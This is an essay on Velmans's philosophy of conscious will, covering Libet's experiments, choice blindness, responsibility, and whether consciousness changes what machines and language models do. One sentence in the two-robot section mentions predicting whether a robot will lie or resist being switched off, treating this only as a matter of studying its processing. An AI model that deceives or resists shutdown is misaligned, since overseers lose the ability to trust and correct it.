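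On this interpretation, the brain commits itself to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the button press. On average, the participants reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press. The decision and the urge would therefore come at about the same time, and people would be fairly good at judging when they had decided. Schurger and colleagues acknowledge that their results show only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, not that it does.

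Later findings have not settled the matter. Jeay Bizot (2023) found preparatory activity a second or more before spontaneous decisions, but a computer could not predict from the recordings which action people would choose until just before they moved. This suggests that the early activity is related more to acting soon than to choosing an action. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reports that Maoz, Mudrik and their colleagues found the readiness potential before arbitrary choices but not before deliberate ones. However, *To jump or not to jump* reports a readiness potential before 192-metre bungee jumps that closely resembled the one before one-metre jumps. These results may be compatible, since the bungee jumpers had presumably already decided to jump and only had to pick the moment.

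There is also evidence that the readiness potential is more than a product of averaging. Brain activity varies less between trials before people act on their own initiative than before they respond to a signal. This suggests consistent preparation, although an accumulator can reproduce the pattern if its noise decreases before the action. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, researchers showed participants the size of their readiness potential after each movement and asked them to reduce it. They found no evidence that people could, and suggested that the potential may be an involuntary part of voluntary action. *The Compass of Commitment* (2025) treats the potential as a marker of inhibitory control, on the grounds that people who stick to a plan have to suppress movements that conflict with it. Velmans had interpreted the studies of finger-lifting and shooting in a similar way.

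If Schurger and colleagues are right, Libet's experiment no longer shows that people choose before they are aware of wanting to act. Velmans would lose his best-known evidence that the choice is preconscious, though he could still point to speech, where words enter awareness already formed. His claims that a preconscious process can be voluntary and belong to the person do not depend on the timing. His claim that experience represents choices accurately would gain some support, because people would be reporting their decisions at roughly the right time.

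Libet had asked his participants to move at no particular moment, so letting a random fluctuation determine when they moved was a good way to do what they had agreed to do. In that sense the fluctuation served their goals, as Velmans requires of a voluntary process, though on its own it hardly seems to. Their more important choice, which Libet's clock did not time, was to take part and follow the instructions.

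### How well people know their own choices

Velmans's account depends on the feeling of choice usually being accurate. In *Précis of The illusion of conscious will* (2004), Wegner argued that this feeling can mislead people, citing hypnosis, Ouija boards and alien hand syndrome, in which a person's hand seems to act by itself. He thought unconscious processes produce both an action and the thought of it. People infer that the thought caused the action if the thought came just before the action and matched it, and no other cause was obvious.

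Pockett describes an experiment by Wegner and Wheatley that tested this idea. People moved a cursor around a screen full of objects and stopped it about every half-minute, knowing that the experimenter could stop it too. After each stop they rated how sure they were that they had caused it, from 0% to 100%. Their ratings averaged only 56% when they had caused the stop themselves, and were the same when the experimenter had caused it if they had heard the name of the object it stopped on one or five seconds earlier. But Wegner and Wheatley had deliberately made it hard to tell who was in control, so the result is weak evidence of how often people make this mistake in everyday life.

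Experiments on choice blindness raise a different difficulty. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one in each. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People detected no more than 26% of the switches. Many explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

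These people had chosen freely and had no reason to feel otherwise, so the experiment does not contradict Velmans's claim that people who feel free usually are. It is harder to reconcile with his broader claim that people usually understand their own motives well enough for everyday purposes. Someone who sincerely explains why they preferred a face they had not chosen is not basing the explanation on the process that made the choice. The choices in the experiment did not matter much, and people might understand their motives better when deciding whom to marry or whether to commit a crime. But Velmans needs evidence of that, especially since he had said he would abandon his idea of complementary perspectives if people's everyday insights turned out to be largely wrong.

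The psychologist Guy Claxton had a simpler doubt. He often tells himself that he is going to get up now, stays in bed, and some time later finds himself halfway through shaving. Velmans replied that a conscious intention can accurately represent what someone wants at that moment even if they do not act on it until later. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim that intentions are accurate harder to test, because a mismatch between intention and action is no longer evidence against it.

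### Illusion and responsibility

Mangan objected that if preconscious processes entirely control what we do, the feeling of conscious control is an illusion. Velmans conceded that people are wrong if they think the feeling itself makes the choice. But he denied that this makes free will an illusion, because an act is free by virtue of the process that selects it, not the feeling that accompanies it. The feeling can be wrong, as when someone feels free to move an amputated limb, but he thought such cases were unusual. In *Why Conscious Free Will Both Is and Isn't an Illusion* (2004), his commentary on Wegner, he said that his account of the illusion was close to Wegner's, although they disagreed about the sense in which conscious will is real.

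Mangan tried to show that feelings help to control thought. He drew on William James's description of the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people cannot recall a name but can sense that the wrong ones do not fit. Mangan argued that such feelings hold a compressed version of what a person wants to say, which consciousness could use to guide the search for words. Velmans agreed that it seems this way from the first-person perspective. But he argued that the brain has already judged a word by the time it feels right, and that the neural correlate of the feeling could do any remaining guiding. His point about timing does not rule out that the feeling affects the next step in the search, so he again has to rely on causal closure.

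Velmans thought his view also explained why courts can hold people responsible. If someone knows that an act is illegal and consciously chooses to do it, that choice reflects their state of mind, whatever brain processes produced it. He imagines a defendant who blames a crime on preconscious processing, and a judge who accepts that the conscious decision is not guilty but says the court will have to jail the defendant's brain.

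The joke shows why people cannot escape blame by separating themselves from their brains, but not when they deserve blame. A seizure also comes from a person's own brain, and nobody would punish them for it. Velmans recognises that the law treats involuntary acts differently, so he still needs his account of what makes a process voluntary. Pockett goes further and suggests that a mind should count as guilty if it contained a conscious or unconscious intention to commit the crime. Velmans's example is easier to defend because the defendant knew what they were choosing. But if people are their unconscious minds as much as their conscious ones, it is not obvious why he should hold them responsible only for choices they knew they were making.

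### What consciousness adds

Velmans returned to these ideas a decade later in *Conscious agency and the preconscious/unconscious self* (2014). He argued that the self that people experience is only the visible "tip" of a much larger preconscious and unconscious self. On this view, people are right to think of themselves as agents but wrong to think that the agent is only the part they are aware of.

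He also gave consciousness a positive role, which he calls "real-izing" things. Something becomes subjectively real for a person only when they experience it for themselves, and without consciousness, he wrote in 2003, "life would be like nothing". He introduced the idea in *Understanding Consciousness* and applied it to Libet's experiment in the 2002 article. The brain prepares the movement first, but the person realises what is going on only when the wish to move enters awareness.

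Calling something "subjectively real" for someone is close to saying that they experience it, so the idea explains little about what experience does. It does explain how Velmans can think that consciousness is important while denying that it fills any gap in the brain's workings. If a dentist could stop a toothache from hurting without changing anything else about the tooth, the patient would have good reason to want the treatment, because the pain is bad to feel. The patient would have that reason even if people were sent to the dentist by the neural correlate of the pain and not by the feeling itself.

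## Whether consciousness would change what a machine does

Velmans's reasoning about the brain also applies to machines. He argued in 2002 that a non-conscious machine could in principle carry out any fully specified procedure. If he is right, and if software acts only through hardware, then an engineer could explain everything a computer does without deciding whether it is conscious.

Velmans's argument is about what a task requires, so it leaves open whether any machine is conscious. He treated that as a separate, more speculative question.

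### Which things are conscious?

Velmans (2007), in *The Co-Evolution of Matter and Consciousness*, distinguishes two kinds of theory. Discontinuity theories hold that consciousness first appeared at some point in evolution, perhaps when brains became complex enough or when humans acquired language. Continuity theories hold that some primitive form of experience has accompanied matter from the beginning and has become more complex as matter has. Velmans prefers continuity theories because he thinks every proposed starting point is arbitrary and nobody has explained why consciousness would suddenly appear there.

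Velmans considers increasingly simple organisms to show how hard it is to decide which ones are conscious. A frog's visual system seems to respond to only four things: lasting contrasts in brightness, moving edges, small moving spots and a general dimming of the light. He finds little reason to conclude that the frog sees nothing, since it may see only those four things. The mimosa plant closes its leaflets when drops of water hit them, stops reacting if the drops continue, and closes them again when a brush strokes them. If the ability to respond and adapt were the test of consciousness, the mimosa and a silicon computer might both pass.

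Continuity theory fits Velmans's wider theory, reflexive monism, but reflexive monism does not require it. Reflexive monism holds that conscious beings are parts of one universe and experience the whole from particular viewpoints. Closer To Truth's *Velmans's Reflexive Monism* quotes him as saying that "at least some" physical entities have the potential for conscious experience, which allows for conscious machines but does not commit him to them. In his reply to the 2002 commentaries, Velmans said that little of his detailed analysis of consciousness depended on continuity theory.

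If experience naturally accompanies matter, it is puzzling that people are unconscious of most of what their brains do. Velmans suggests that the brain may prevent overload by inhibiting consciousness of most of its information, and that attention lifts this inhibition. Alternatively, the information people attend to may drown out the rest, as an orchestra drowns out whispers in the audience. On either view, a computer would not need a special ingredient to become conscious, though its experience might be nothing like a person's.

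Velmans admits that the evidence does not decide between the two kinds of theory and that he chose continuity for its elegance. Even if every bit of matter has some experience, continuity does not explain why the matter in a brain gives rise to one person's experience while the matter in a table presumably does not produce anything similar.

### Does it matter what a machine is made of?

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a machine organised like a person, down to the fine details, would have the same experiences, whatever it was made of. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same work. If the person's experiences faded or changed along the way, the person could not notice, because noticing would affect what they said or did, and the chips keep that the same. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone could be so wrong about their own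 experiences, so he concludes that the experiences would not change.

Velmans (1995), in *The Relation of Consciousness to the Material World*, replied that a difference can exist even if nobody can notice it. A completely non-conscious machine could not notice that it was non-conscious, but someone could program it to respond as if it were conscious.

On Chalmers's view, a system made of beer cans would have human experiences if its parts affected one another in the right way. Velmans (1998), reviewing Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind* under the same title, found it highly counterintuitive that the material should make no difference. He also objected that a thing's function depends on who is looking at it, and asked whether a statue on his desk really has a different experience when it serves as an incense holder rather than an ornament.

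The statue is a poor counterexample because Chalmers is concerned with how a system's parts affect one another, which does not change when its owner finds a new use for it. The beer cans are a harder case for Chalmers, but Velmans is in a weak position to object because his own preferred theory associates some form of experience with all matter.

Velmans's discussion of thermostats is more persuasive. A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the temperature changes and switches the heating on or off. The thermostat could control the temperature of a closed room just as well as a person who went by whether they felt hot or cold. If the strip experiences anything, there is no reason to think the experience resembles feeling hot or cold. By the same reasoning, a machine that talked about pain might be conscious but experience nothing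 like pain.

In *Functional theories can describe many features of conscious phenomenology*, Velmans (2022) still held that no account of a system's functions explains why it is conscious. He discussed a proposal that links consciousness to a geometry of the space around an observer, and replied that a guided missile can calculate its position in the surrounding terrain without being conscious. A continuity theorist would have to qualify this reply and say only that the missile has no experience of the kind people would recognise.

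### Two robots and a hot iron

Velmans's account has clear implications for the following example, though he does not give it himself. Suppose that two robots run the same program and receive the same input, but only one is conscious because they are made of different materials. The materials have to differ because Velmans takes it to be a natural fact that certain physical states come with certain experiences, so exact physical copies should have the same experiences.

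Someone touches each robot's hand with a hot iron. Both robots pull away, avoid the iron from then on and say it hurt. When asked whether they really felt pain or are only programmed to say so, both insist they felt it. An observer who understood the program could predict all this without knowing which robot was conscious, and could not find out by watching them.

On this account, the way to predict whether a robot will follow instructions, lie or resist being switched off is to study its processing. Learning that it was conscious might still help if only certain kinds of processing come with consciousness. For example, if only systems that spread information widely among their parts were conscious, we could infer that a conscious robot did this too. But the prediction would still depend on how the robot handled information, not on what it felt.

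Consciousness would matter to the robots themselves. In Velmans's terms, only the conscious robot "real-izes" the pain, and nothing is real for the other one. That would be a good reason to keep the iron away from the conscious robot, though it may be impossible to tell which one that is.

### What is left for human experience to do?

If a machine could do everything a person does without experiencing anything, it is hard to see what experience contributes in people. One possible reply is that something can help with a task even if the task can be done without it. Feathers help birds fly, although aeroplanes fly without them. Similarly, pain could help people avoid hot irons even if a robot can avoid them without feeling any.

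But an aeroplane flies differently from a bird, whereas Velmans's machine works to the same specification as the brain. Losing its feathers would change how a bird flew, but swapping the robot that felt pain for the one that did not would leave every step of the processing the same.

A better reply for a dual-aspect theorist is that the specification describes a mind only from the outside, so two systems could meet it and still differ in their underlying nature. In a person, whatever meets the specification is psychophysical, so the pain is an aspect of the process that moves the hand, not an optional addition to it. It is then reasonable to say that the person pulls away in pain and the non-conscious robot pulls away without it. But this does not show that the way pain feels influences the hand, since both hands move the same way.

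### Why trust what people say?

A similar problem arises with what people say about their experiences. The non-conscious robot's processing makes it say that the iron hurt. If the physical world is causally closed, a person's brain also contains a sufficient physical cause for saying this, so it may seem that people would say the same thing whether or not they felt anything.

Velmans can answer that a person's experience and its neural correlate carry the same information, and that the correlate does not occur without the experience. A report caused by the correlate will then usually be right about the experience, just as someone who could read the magnetic patterns on Velmans's videotape of *Hamlet* could correctly describe the picture on the screen without looking at it.

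This answer assumes that experiences and their correlates occur together, but researchers match brain states to experiences largely by asking people what they experience. People can check the match without relying on a report only in their own case. They know that hot irons hurt because they have been burned, and they can reasonably suppose that others with similar brains feel much the same. They have less reason to suppose this about a robot made of something else. A machine's report of pain can therefore be poor evidence that it feels pain, even when the same words from a person would be good evidence.

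Even a person's knowledge of their own pain raises a difficulty. If believing that one is in pain is a kind of processing, the non-conscious robot has that belief too, and is just as sure. Velmans can say that the person has the pain as well as the belief. But causal closure implies that the physical explanation of what the person says about the pain need not mention how it felt.

Velmans's best attempt at an experiment on function and consciousness, which concerns blindsight, also relies on reports. People with blindsight cannot see in half of their visual field because of damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain, but they can often guess correctly what is there. In a 1974 study by Weiskrantz and colleagues, one patient distinguished horizontal from vertical stripes 30 times out of 30 without seeing them. Velmans suggests that the information reaches part of the brain but does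 not spread through the rest.

Velmans imagines a silicon implant that spreads information from a patient's blind side through the brain. Patients with the implant could then identify objects on that side with confidence, learn from them and act on them. If they still reported not consciously seeing the objects, this would suggest that spreading the information is not enough for consciousness.

Velmans presents this as a reason to doubt Chalmers, but it would not refute him. The patients would say different things from sighted people, so something in their brains would have to work differently too. Chalmers's claim is about systems that work in exactly the same way, and Velmans concedes that Chalmers may be right that no experiment could tell such systems apart. If the patients instead said they could now see the objects, that would not show that silicon can be conscious, because the experience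 might still depend on the living brain around the implant.

### Virtual machines and ordinary chips

Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley hold that mental states are states of virtual machines and have real effects, so in their view consciousness would change what a machine does. A virtual machine is one that exists because software is running, such as the chess player that a chess program creates. If the program moves its queen because a bishop is threatening it, the threat explains the move, even though nobody could find the threat by looking at the chip under a microscope.

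If experiences are states of this kind, the example of the two robots makes no sense, because robots with the same processing would have the same experiences. Taking away a robot's pain would mean taking away some of the processing that makes it avoid the iron.

Velmans agrees that software has effects but denies that this explains experience. In a note to the 2002 article, Velmans discussed a related suggestion by E. M. Dewar. The generators that feed an electricity grid pull one another into step, as if a governor were controlling them all, though the grid has no such device. Dewar thought consciousness might be a similar property of interacting neurons. Velmans replied that few people would call the national grid conscious.

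The grid shows that something can be virtual and have effects without being conscious in any recognisable way. Sloman and Chrisley can accept this and say that only virtual machines with the right organisation have experiences. They still disagree with Velmans about whether a complete description of that organisation would leave out what the experience is like.

Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig start from a similar idea. They argue that if consciousness affects how a system's states change over time, then AI that runs on conventional chips is not conscious. Engineers design and test chips to do exactly what their specification requires, so consciousness cannot change the outcome. For example, if consciousness were a field that could alter the firing of neurons, as Libet proposed, it could not alter the behavior of a chip that always followed its specification.

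Velmans can accept this argument and still think that a computer might be conscious, because he denies that experience alters the course of physical events even in a brain. If human experience does not need to intervene, its inability to intervene in a chip is no reason to think the chip lacks experience. Sloman and Chrisley can also resist the conclusion, because they think consciousness makes a difference by being part of the computation. A chip that follows its specification perfectly could then still be running a conscious program. The reliability of chips is therefore a problem only for people who think that consciousness has effects beyond those of the computation.

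### Machines that talk about themselves

The question has become more pressing now that machines talk fluently. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes seriously the possibility that the most advanced AI systems will be as richly conscious as people within five to thirty years. He takes equally seriously the possibility that their resemblance to people is "a shadow play of empty mimicry". Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so a model could learn to describe feelings whether or not it had any.

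Schwitzgebel also raises the possibility that consciousness requires biological processes that silicon chips could never replicate. In 1995 Velmans likewise allowed that information might have to take a neurochemical form to be conscious. But he pointed out that this could not be the whole explanation, because most of what living brains do is unconscious.

Researchers can test whether a language model's statements about itself are more than imitation by altering its internal activity in a known way, without telling it, and asking whether it detects anything. If it correctly identifies the change more often than chance, and does not report changes that never happened, its answers depend at least partly on its internal activity. Such answers would help people understand how the model works or what it is likely to do.

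On Velmans's account, a language model that described its internal states accurately would not thereby show that it was conscious. He made the point in 1995 about personal computers, which can detect some of their own internal states and print error messages about them. He thought this did not show whether a computer was aware of anything. The language model's descriptions would be far more sophisticated, but both robots in the earlier example would also describe their internal states accurately.
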